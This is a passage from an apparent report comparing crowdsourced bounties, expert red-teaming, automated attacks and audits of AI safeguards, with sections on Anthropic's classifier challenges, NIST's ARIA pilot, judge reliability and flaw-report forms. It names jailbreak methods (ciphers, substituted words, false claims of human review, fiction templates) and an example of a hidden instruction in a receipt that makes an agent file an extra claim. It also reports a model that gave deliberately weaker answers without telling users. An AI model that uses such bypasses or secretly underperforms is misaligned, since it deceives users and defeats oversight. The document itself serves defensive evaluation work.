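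Bounty testers also got less feedback than challengers. They mostly got one report on which answers had passed and one chance to resubmit, while challengers could have the grader check their attempts as they worked. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow a model's instructions to learn whether they worked. The company also left the demo's filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

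The challenge's result also depended on when it ended. If Anthropic had closed it after five days, it could have reported that hundreds of people had failed to break the system. The result depended on the judge too. Anthropic decided that the second winner's method was only borderline. That participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially rework the prompt for some other questions. A more lenient judge would have counted two universal jailbreaks.

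The count of 339 seems to leave out anyone who tried the first question and failed, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing that question.

Bounty testers did find a serious flaw of another kind. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced its success to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) after the filter had flagged a reply. Like Alder's slow-database failure, this fault lay outside the model, but a tester using the ordinary interface still found it because the extra text was visible on the screen.

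Many of the other high scores came from exploiting the grader. Some testers reworded dangerous questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored well because of their length. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report met that standard on more than five of the ten questions.

The government testers' findings partly overlap with the challenge's. In both cases, attackers succeeded with ciphers, substituted words and prompt injection. The government testers also got past the filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text, and by scattering a forbidden request among harmless material. One of their universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard instead of just blocking that attack.

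Lack of access may explain why the crowds missed these weaknesses, but these tests can't separate its effect from that of other differences. Anthropic supports the access explanation, saying that filter scores and internal documents helped the government testers aim their attacks. It also says that repeated testing let them find more complex flaws. It describes bounties as a source of many varied reports and expert teams as better at subtle attacks, which fits the earlier calculation of what many short-term and a few long-term testers are likely to find. But the government testers also had specialist skills and more than one chance, and they worked partly on different versions. Anthropic gives neither their hours nor their number of attempts.

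### The redesigned filters

One of the original filters checked only the prompt and the other only the reply, so attackers could hide a request by splitting it into pieces, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper of January 2026, describes a single filter that checks both together.

That filter took more computing power to run, so Anthropic added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic during a month of use.

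Anthropic ran bounties on four versions. It counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The last column counts attacks that got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
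| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters between the first version and the last, but that drop is based on very few flaws. If the two versions were equally weak and their 14 flaws fell at random among their 893,000 queries, the last version, with 22% of the queries, would have about a 15% chance of getting at most one flaw. The improvement is plausible, especially since the redesign addresses a known weakness, but the counts alone don't establish it.

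Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two versions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers practice questions with their grading guides. Bigger prizes and better guidance should make universal jailbreaks easier to find, while lower rewards for partial attacks may have discouraged people from reporting them. The versions also protected different models, though Anthropic doesn't think that mattered much.

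The first row lists four universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions only one for the first generation. That article is probably referring to the February 2025 challenge, whereas the four come from a later bounty on a newer implementation of the same design.

Those four took an average of 27 hours each to develop, by the testers' own estimates. The only one against the single filter took 100 hours. A tester would have to work more than 14 hours a day to fit that into a one-week event, and Alder's weekend testers had 12 hours in total. A crowd can therefore produce deep work if the event lasts long enough and the prize is worth the time, but only a few members may do it.

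In the most informative comparison, reported in a footnote, bounty testers sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Both groups attacked the same version, so a difference between filters can't explain why only the experts succeeded. The footnote doesn't identify the experts or specify how long they worked or what access they had. The paper's acknowledgements list CAISI, AISI and FAR.AI, a research organisation, as testers of various versions, but that doesn't establish who found these jailbreaks.

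Bounty testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and Anthropic said when it published the results that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak in it. But a similar bounty had missed universal jailbreaks in the previous version, even though its testers made almost three times as many queries. How much weight to give the new record therefore depends partly on whether the same experts also tried to break the final version.

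The jailbreaks may also be less useful to attackers than their number suggests. Disguising a conversation makes the task harder for the model. Two attacks that did this reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get worse answers, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

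### The same applications tested in three ways

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried several kinds of test on the same applications in a pilot called ARIA. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications had up to three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip. NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for serious ones. A plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

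Each task had three levels of testing. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) explains that model testing should confirm what an application is supposed to do, red-teaming should stress it, and field testing should show how people use it normally. Model testing used a short list of fixed prompts. Red-teaming was open to any adult living in the United States, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Field testers used the applications until they had the information they wanted, then filled in a questionnaire.

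Annotators judged the conversations. NIST (2025) combined their judgements with the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

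NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task. The trip planner got its worst risk score from the attackers, the television application from ordinary users, and the meal planner from the fixed prompts. An organisation that ran only one kind of test would have missed the worst score for two of the three applications.

Nothing in these examples appeared at only one level. Five of the annotators' questions were the same at all three levels, giving 15 comparisons across the three applications. In four of those, the fixed prompts scored zero while both red-teaming and field testing scored above zero. Three of the four concerned risk and one concerned usefulness. So the clearest difference was between testing with fixed prompts and testing with real people, whether or not those people were attacking the system.

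The shortness of the script may be enough to explain this. The trip planner's script had five prompts, including one about a friend in a wheelchair and one about quieter "sensory days" at tourist attractions. An application that fails on 45% of such prompts still has a 5% chance of passing all five.

The meal planner showed the opposite pattern. On two of the annotators' risk questions, it scored 9 and 7 with the fixed prompts but about 3 on each in red-teaming. The eight fixed prompts were demanding. They included requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease, and one specified that the food be as raw as possible. A few well-chosen prompts can produce a worse average than hundreds of attempts by people of mixed ability. NIST doesn't establish that this happened here, but the possibility is a reason to include a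 small scripted test even when a crowd is available.

Field testing also measured how useful the answers were to users, which attackers are badly placed to judge. Users of the television application gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, but risk scores of 5 on each of three questions about how helpful, complete and satisfying its answers were. One possible reason is that the application avoided spoilers by withholding information it was allowed to give. NIST also counts that as a failure and told its red-teamers to look for it, but the scores combine withheld information with leaks. If Alder refused to discuss any bill that mentioned an illness, members would complain long before someone competing for a prize reported it.

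The ARIA pilot was small for the number of comparisons readers might draw from it. Seven annotators covered 508 conversations, and in 111 of 741 judgments they couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. The results support using scripts, crowds and ordinary users together, but they can't show what an inside team would have added, because ARIA had no equivalent of a months-long audit.

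### A human competition against automated attacks

A developer could also replace some of the people with software. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that had allowed as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed, published set, an automated search that adapted to them succeeded over 95% of the time.

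The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. They produced 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against another.

The perfect record is the group's combined result. If each of 500 people has only a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. So the record could come from many mediocre attackers, a few excellent ones or both. Nasr and colleagues didn't give the people and the software equal budgets, so the result also doesn't show which is better value.

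Another of their results isolates the effect of access better than anything in Anthropic's tests. The automated search succeeded against one defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. The defence and the general method of attack stayed the same, so knowledge of the design probably caused the increase. A developer that wants its crowd to find more could publish a description of its safeguards, as Anthropic did for its first bounty testers.

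### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 outsiders reportedly found a weakness in a model that specialist evaluators had just examined. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't otherwise be sure of complying.

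According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the government had since learned of a way to bypass them. The company reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, known software vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without any bypass.

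This case can't count in favour of either method. It would be a good example of a crowd beating contracted evaluators if the bypass had come from a public bounty, but Daily Excelsior's *Anthropic Ships Its Most Powerful Model With Built-In Refusals* says it reportedly came from a company, not a government agency, and doesn't mention a bounty. The bypass was also narrow, by Anthropic's account. Testers searching for a universal jailbreak can truthfully report finding none while a dozen narrow ones remain, and may even have seen this one and judged it unimportant. The government's letter gave no technical details, so the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's description.

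The launch did expose a disagreement that the search for jailbreaks wasn't designed to find. On page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. In *Grounded*, aicentral recounts that developers noticed within hours and objected. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to tell users whenever this happened. Anthropic already knew about the behaviour, so the public didn't find a hidden flaw, but hundreds of people reading the system card from the user's side judged it differently from the people who wrote it.

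System cards could allow better comparisons if they listed who found each flaw, which version it affected and which other teams had tested that version. Developers can publish all of this without describing the attack.

### Findings that only one kind of tester reported

The table below lists a cause only where the evidence favours it over the alternatives, and "unknown" where several fit about equally well. No entry concerns a developer's honesty or internal practices because none of these tests was designed to assess them, so the table could not have included a problem like Alder's manager closing the report in March.

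| Finding | Who reported it | Who didn't | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users received text after Anthropic's filter had flagged it | One tester in the two-month bounty | The other bounty testers, apparently | Unknown; numbers may have helped, since it appeared in one report of 113 |
| Universal jailbreak of the February 2025 demo | Public challenge | Two-month bounty, on a stricter version | Unknown; version, feedback and luck all fit |
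| False claims of human review got past the filters | US and UK institutes | Public challenge, among its most successful methods | Unknown; access, skill and time all fit |
| Universal jailbreak of the single filter after 100 hours | One bounty tester | The other bounty testers | Time, probably with skill |
| Universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version | Experts outside the bounty | Bounty testers | Skill, with automated tools; their time and access are unpublished |
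| Risks in ARIA's trip planner that scored zero with fixed prompts | Red-teamers and field testers | Fixed prompts | Numbers, since the script had only five prompts |
| Much higher risk scores for ARIA's meal planner | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers and field testers, who found less risk | Unknown; the choice of prompts may explain it |
| Successful attacks where automated search failed | Human competition | Automated search | Unknown; numbers and skill both fit |
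| Rise in success from 76% to 95% against one defence | Automated attacker that knew the design | Automated attacker that didn't | Access |

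## Making the findings repeatable and comparable

One of Alder's testers hid an instruction in a receipt, and Alder filed an extra claim. The insurer needs to know whether another team can reproduce this result on the same version of Alder, whether the receipt works on a later version or on another company's assistant, and whether different testers would have thought of the attack. A finding can pass one of these checks and fail the others. Four common problems affect each check differently.

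| Problem | Same attack on the same version | Same attack on another version or model | Another team searching afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | A real flaw may fail on a retry, and a fluke may look like a flaw | One failed attempt doesn't show that the new version resists the attack | A team may try the right idea once and drop it |
| Silent updates | The version may no longer exist | Nobody knows which change made the difference | The teams may have searched different systems |
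| Judge errors | The judge may have accepted a harmless reply | The judge may make more mistakes with one model's style | The teams may disagree about what counts as a find |
| Missing records | Nobody can rebuild the conditions | Nobody can hold the other conditions fixed | Nobody can tell how hard either team looked |

Silent updates are especially common in commercial products. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users usually can't see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw once the developer has fixed it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), new versions of language models usually appear within weeks. The insurer should therefore keep a working copy of the version of Alder it tested, though the copy will stop working if the supplier retires the underlying model.

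### Running the same attack again

After the hidden-instruction competition published in March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded. Many failed the second time, even on the model they had originally worked on. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same share as on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A recorded success against a robust model was therefore no more likely to be a fluke than one against a weaker model.

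Each attack was rerun only once per model. A success rate of 50% could mean that every attack works half the time, or that half of them always work and the rest were flukes. Rerunning each attack five times would show which is true. In the first case, about 94% of the attacks would succeed between one and four times, while in the second, each would succeed five times or never. Some failures may also be due to updates made between the original attempts and the reruns.

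Records usually make attacks look more reliable than they are, because people record the attempts that worked. Suppose the tester sends Alder her receipt ten times and the attack works once. At that rate, an engineer who tries it three times has about a 73% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report if it mentions only the success.

### Trying the attack on other models

In the same reruns, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, they worked between 25% and 64% of the time.

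This asymmetry arises partly because the two models fail at different rates. Suppose people try the same 1,000 attacks on both models, and 420 beat the weak model, 69 beat the robust one and 40 beat both. Those 40 are 58% of the attacks that beat the robust model but under 10% of those that beat the weak one, so attacks will seem to spread more easily from the robust model to the weak one.

However, arithmetic can't explain the results on a single target. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on Sonnet 4.5 at least 44% of the time, compared with 1% for attacks that had succeeded against Qwen. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to overcome strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which most models share. A weak model also falls for simple tricks that other models resist, so testing attacks on a robust model would filter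 them out.

The scenarios may also have differed in difficulty, and the 13 in which attackers beat Opus 4.5 may have been the easiest to attack on any model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for another, which the researchers say may have inflated the transfer rates.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 agent competition, attacks that worked on robust models were more likely to work on other models too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. So if Alder's supplier replaces the model with its successor, the insurer should start by retrying the old attacks.

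How much the insurer learns from a retest depends on how well the attacks distinguish a repaired system from an unrepaired one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate this. Suppose a set of attacks breaks Alder 90% of the time if the repair failed and 10% of the time if it worked. An unsuccessful attempt is then nine times as likely if the repair worked as if it failed (90% against 10%). A second set that also breaks an unrepaired Alder 90% of the time, but breaks a repaired one 85% of the time, is much less useful for checking the repair, because an unsuccessful attempt is only 1.5 times as likely if the repair worked (15% against 10%).

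### Whether other testers would find it

Rerunning an attack can't show whether anyone else would have thought of it. The competition offers a little evidence on this, because Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked with small changes in at least three scenarios. For each of four templates, a single participant wrote every attack, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

If each of the 464 participants had a 1 in 464 chance of finding a given template, a second crowd of the same size would find it 63% of the time, and a team of five about 1% of the time. But the 1 in 464 estimate is based on only one person finding the template, so the second crowd's true chance could be anywhere from 3% to more than 99%.

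The answer also depends on how precisely one describes the finding. One of the four was the simulation template that worked in 21 scenarios, but over 9,000 attempts in the competition used some kind of simulation, game or fiction. Another crowd would almost certainly have thought of the general idea, but might not have found the wording that worked in so many scenarios.

There is even less evidence about audits, because developers rarely pay two teams to examine the same thing. The four teams that searched for a planted objective come closest, but they didn't all have the same access.

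### Turning submissions into test sets

Both competitions' organisers kept some of the successful attacks as a fixed test for other models. For the 2025 competition, they first used a stricter automated judge to remove doubtful successes, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 across 22 models and 44 scenarios, so most combinations supplied all five.

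Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks per combination, including those from the pilot round, for a total of 2,679. Fewer were from robust models because people had rarely beaten them. The set includes 344 attacks that were first used successfully against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 against Opus 4.5. The overall success rate on this set therefore mostly measures resistance to attacks that beat weaker models.

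The researchers also kept the attacks that had originally beaten each model in that model's test. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the set, or about 67 attacks. People had originally beaten it with 44 of the attacks, and at least half of those worked again, so they account for at least 22 of its failures. A model that wasn't in the competition has no such attacks to raise its failure rate.

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed on 16% of the set, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks originally made against the older model had worked on it again, the older model would still have failed on about 37% of the others, so the newer model seems better at resisting these attacks. The result doesn't show how the newer model would perform against people attacking it directly.

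Fixed sets of attacks become less useful as developers train against them and attackers invent new ones. To slow this, the organisers of the 2025 competition planned to keep their set on a private leaderboard and update it through further competitions. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update theirs every quarter. Each update makes the test more current, but new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone also runs the new attacks on the old models.

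### How precise a success rate is

In the March 2026 competition, testers made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and about 60 (0.5%) succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of that rate is √(0.005 × 0.995 / 12,000), or about 0.064 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.37% to 0.63%.

But a skilled tester succeeds more often than others, and someone who finds a working trick will use it again. The correlation ρ measures how alike one tester's results are. It is 0 when one attempt doesn't help predict the same person's next attempt, and 1 when all of that person's attempts end the same way. If each tester makes m attempts, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

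With 130 testers, the low end for most models in the competition, m is about 92. If we assume a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 91 × 0.05, or about 5.6, so the 12,000 attempts carry as much information as about 2,200 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of √5.6, or about 2.4, to roughly 0.2% to 0.8%.

This interval is still too narrow if some testers made many more attempts than others. Across the whole competition, the 50 most active people made 88% of the attempts. If 50 of the 130 testers made the same share of the attempts on Opus 4.5, the average attempt came from someone who made about 188, and the interval widens to roughly 0.1% to 0.9%. The 0.05 is an assumption, but anyone with the full log could estimate the real figure.

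Opus 4.5 remains clearly more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed 8.5% of the time. Smaller gaps are less certain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 1.0% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 1.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain if each had about 12,000 attempts and a similar correlation. The competition's published intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, seem to treat every attempt as independent.

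### Why success rates are hard to compare

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so two precisely estimated rates can still measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Published comparisons often fail one of these conditions.

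Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the older method got one try at each request, while the new one got 392, under varied settings. A request with a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 plain requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B, set to give very random output. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best of the 17 sophisticated jailbreaks in that study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

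Some of the requests in these studies aren't harmful either. The same set of 160 included a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with only one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

A judge can make two equally safe systems look different, even when both are tested with the same requests and the same number of tries. Suppose half of the attacks succeed on each system. On system A, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of (76% + 16%) / 2, or 46%. On system B, it recognises 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, so it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

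In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found disagreements of this kind when they gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable than Llama 3, at 4.4% against 1.9%, although that gap could be chance. Another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%. A human reader found little difference between the two models.

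The first judge had missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 wrote, and the second had flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Raising the pass mark from 3 to 5 on one judge's scale of 1 to 5 also reduced the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The human labels came from one of the researchers working alone, so they are only a reference point. Wan and colleagues also found that, of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

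Automated judges can miss most successful attacks or count failed ones as successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. At the measured error rates, a specialised classifier would count about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. One general chat model, which recognised only 6% of the real successes, would count about seven for every 100.

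*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges did little better than chance at deciding whether replies to adversarial attacks were harmful. Its more than 6,400 human labels cover only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result doesn't mean that judges get half of all replies wrong. It suggests that a second automated judge isn't a reliable check on the first. The judges also sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer.

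False acceptances especially inflate the results of attacks that make many attempts. One method in that study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If the judge wrongly accepts one harmless reply in 1,000, the method is almost certain to record a success even against a model that never fails. In one comparison, this method appeared to be the most successful, but it was the least successful once the researchers corrected for false acceptances.

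A crowd also makes many attempts, so even a small error rate in judging them can produce many false successes. Alder's testers sent 20,000 messages, and the judge accepted 600 as successful attacks. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks, about 200 of those 600 are false. The insurer could have a person check random samples of accepted and rejected messages for each version of Alder, then correct each version's success rate separately.

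### What each method leaves on record

A crowdsourced event can leave a log of every message and reply. Another team can resend the messages, apply a new judge or recalculate the success rate. But a few testers may have produced most of the log, and it may contain little about why testers chose their attacks, how long they worked or which parts of the system they ignored. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough to answer their questions.

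An audit can produce a report that explains what caused a problem and why the auditors rejected other explanations. But the evidence may be secret, as much of it was in METR's report on Anthropic, so a reader may be able to follow the argument but not repeat the work.

Alder's auditors can identify which parts of their work others could repeat. Another team with a test copy could slow the claims database and enter the same 100 test claims without seeing any member's records. It couldn't repeat the interview with the engineer who wrote the March report, because she now knows what the auditors found and may answer differently.

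Auditors can also preserve evidence they can't publish. *Beyond F1* (2026), which tests software that scans AI models for security problems, keeps a frozen set of its raw outputs, software versions and reviewed judgements. The set includes checksums, short codes that are calculated from a file's contents and change if anyone alters the file. If Alder's auditors publish the checksum of a sealed evidence file, a second team that later gets permission to read the file can confirm that nobody has edited it since.

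### A minimum flaw report

People who find a flaw in an AI system often leave no useful record. Longpre says they tend to email a single company, post the flaw on social media before someone else does, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it. He proposes a report form that makes a flaw easy to reproduce and prioritise, and a way to send the report to everyone who can help fix the flaw.

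People who report problems want short forms, but the people who handle the reports want detail. While developing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found forms with from seven to 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model's version, the reporter's location and whether the reporter used a website, an app or another product, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows others only when they apply.

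Ordinary security reports also leave out details that matter for AI. A template in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) covers the affected system, the type of flaw, its severity, a description and the steps to reproduce it, but not how often those steps work. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) would add the success rate, the model's settings, anything it had stored in memory and the tools it was allowed to use. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) found that bug bounty reports mix what reporters demonstrated with what they think could happen, and suggests putting these in separate fields and listing what is unknown.

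Together these suggest a short report that the insurer could require for every flaw. The entries below are for the receipt.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version, date and time | Alder 2.3, Saturday at 14:10 |
| Access and location | Member website, test account, Ohio |
| Settings and state | New conversation, empty memory, permission to file claims |
| Exact input | Receipt file and the member's message, both attached |
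| Rule it broke | Alder must not file a claim before the member confirms it |
| Result | Alder filed an extra claim for $80; full reply attached |
| Frequency | 7 of 10 attempts, each in a new conversation |
| How the tester judged success | The claims log shows a claim with no confirmation |
| Harm demonstrated | One false claim in the test system |
| Harm suspected | A criminal could send members altered receipts |
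| Unknown | Whether other kinds of document work |
| Already told | The insurer, but not the model's supplier |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%. Even so, an engineer who sees that result has reason not to close the report after one failed try. If the output is illegal to possess, the tester should describe it without attaching it. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey gave guidance on handling child sexual abuse material.

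The report should also reach others whose systems may have the same flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes coordination centres that would tag each report with the model it affects and forward it to organisations that subscribe to that tag. The insurer could then learn about flaws that other companies found in the model Alder runs on.

Cattell and colleagues warn that a developer can reject a valid report by claiming the failures are within the system's normal error rate, which outsiders can't check. They propose automated checks to reproduce the problem and an independent panel to settle disagreements. The panel would need to know the number of attempts as well as the failures.

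### A minimum audit record

The report form above would cover only the individual flaws, but an audit's conclusions may rest on hundreds of documents. The auditors should therefore keep a separate record for the audit as a whole and publish as much of it as they can.

- The questions the audit set out to answer, the versions it covered and the dates of the work.
- The documents, systems and people the auditors asked for, and which of these the developer refused or delayed.
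- Each conclusion with the evidence for it, marked as public, available to a second auditor or available to nobody else.
- The other explanations the auditors considered, and the test or document that counted against each.
- How they chose any sample, such as the 60 closed reports, so that another team could draw a new one.
- What they looked for without finding, how they looked, and how often that method finds known flaws.
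- The developer's corrections and removals, and whether the auditors think the removals affect a reader's view of the conclusions.
- The location and checksum of the sealed evidence, who can grant access to it and how long it will be kept.

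## Combining the two methods in one testing plan

The insurer held its weekend event before its audit, but it could have reversed the order or alternated between the two. The order determines what each group knows when it starts, and so which flaws it's likely to find.

### Who should go first

If the crowd goes first, the auditors can start from its results. The insurer gives them the full log, every report including the duplicates, and a working copy of the version people attacked. Suppose the claims database had slowed down for an hour during Alder's weekend, and three testers had reported that a claim went through before they answered. The judge would have recorded three successes, but an auditor would look for what the three conversations had in common and might identify the slow database within days.

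That evidence can disappear before the auditors arrive. If engineers spend Monday patching each reported conversation, they may remove the symptoms and leave the cause. But the insurer can't leave members exposed until the audit, so it should repair the live system at once and keep an unrepaired copy for the auditors. Delay has become riskier in ordinary software too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that separate finders increasingly discover the same vulnerability as AI models get better at finding them. From January 2027, the company will normally give software makers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90.

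The crowd's findings can also narrow the audit. Auditors who open a file of 600 successful attacks may spend most of their six months on attacks like those. They would do better to spend a few days writing down their own suspicions before they read the file. Starting with a crowd makes most sense for a new product whose owner doesn't yet know what to worry about.

If auditors go first, they can give the crowd a description of the system, a list of actions worth attacking and a set of repairs to try to break. Alder's auditors might explain how the software recognises a confirmation and challenge people to get a claim filed without one. The crowd then attacks the repaired version, so its results apply to the software members will use.

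Testers who are briefed on the audit may look only where the auditors have already looked. The woman who found the Vietnamese error wasn't following the insurer's prize list, and a detailed briefing would leave fewer testers searching on their own as she did. The insurer can reduce this risk by briefing a random half of the testers and comparing what the two halves find. It also has to leave out of the briefing anything it can't risk being leaked. Starting with an audit makes sense when a single failure could do serious harm, because the auditors can find some of the worst problems before the crowdsourced testers get access. It wastes money if the system still has many flaws that any visitor could quickly find.

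Alternating rounds of crowdsourced red-teaming and auditing let each group use the other's latest findings. The American and British institutes' work on Anthropic's filters moved toward this arrangement. According to Anthropic, the work began as consultations and grew into continuing access at several stages of development. Meanwhile, bounty testers attacked other versions of the same filters.

Claude Fable 5 went through unplanned rounds of this kind in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that specialists tested the model's safeguards before launch, but researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led the US government to restrict it. Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic opened another bounty on HackerOne. Each group gave the next one something to check, but some of them worked together only after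 a government order.

Alternating between the two methods takes time. If sorting and passing on the results takes a week each time, four handovers take four weeks of a six-month project. Each repair also changes the system, so nobody can safely add up the findings from different rounds. Alternating is still worthwhile for a product that changes every month or two, provided the same auditors come back.

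### A standing bounty as a bridge

Someone should keep looking for flaws after the event closes and the auditors leave, and a standing bug bounty can cover that period. Bozdemir and colleagues see bounties and contests as complementary because bounties expose problems in released products, while contests show how testers' skills vary and how attack ideas spread.

Anthropic has used one temporary bounty to supply testers for the next. Anthropic (2025) invited people from an earlier programme, along with new applicants, to attack unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Four days later, the company moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. They could use what they had learned about the old filters, which new recruits would have had to learn from scratch.

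Anthropic now runs an open-ended programme, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), in which accepted testers can submit reports at any time. Testers get free access to a test copy of Anthropic's most advanced public model, with the same filters, and sometimes take part in targeted rounds on filters the company hopes to launch. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects attacks. An auditor could use the same data, for instance by asking what staff did after each alert.

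The programme covers only a small part of what an audit would. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. Software faults go to a separate channel. Participants sign a secrecy agreement that forbids them from disclosing jailbreaks, even ones Anthropic has fixed, so auditors need their own right to read the reports. The reports are also a poor basis for a Good–Turing estimate, because testers have little reason to file a duplicate.

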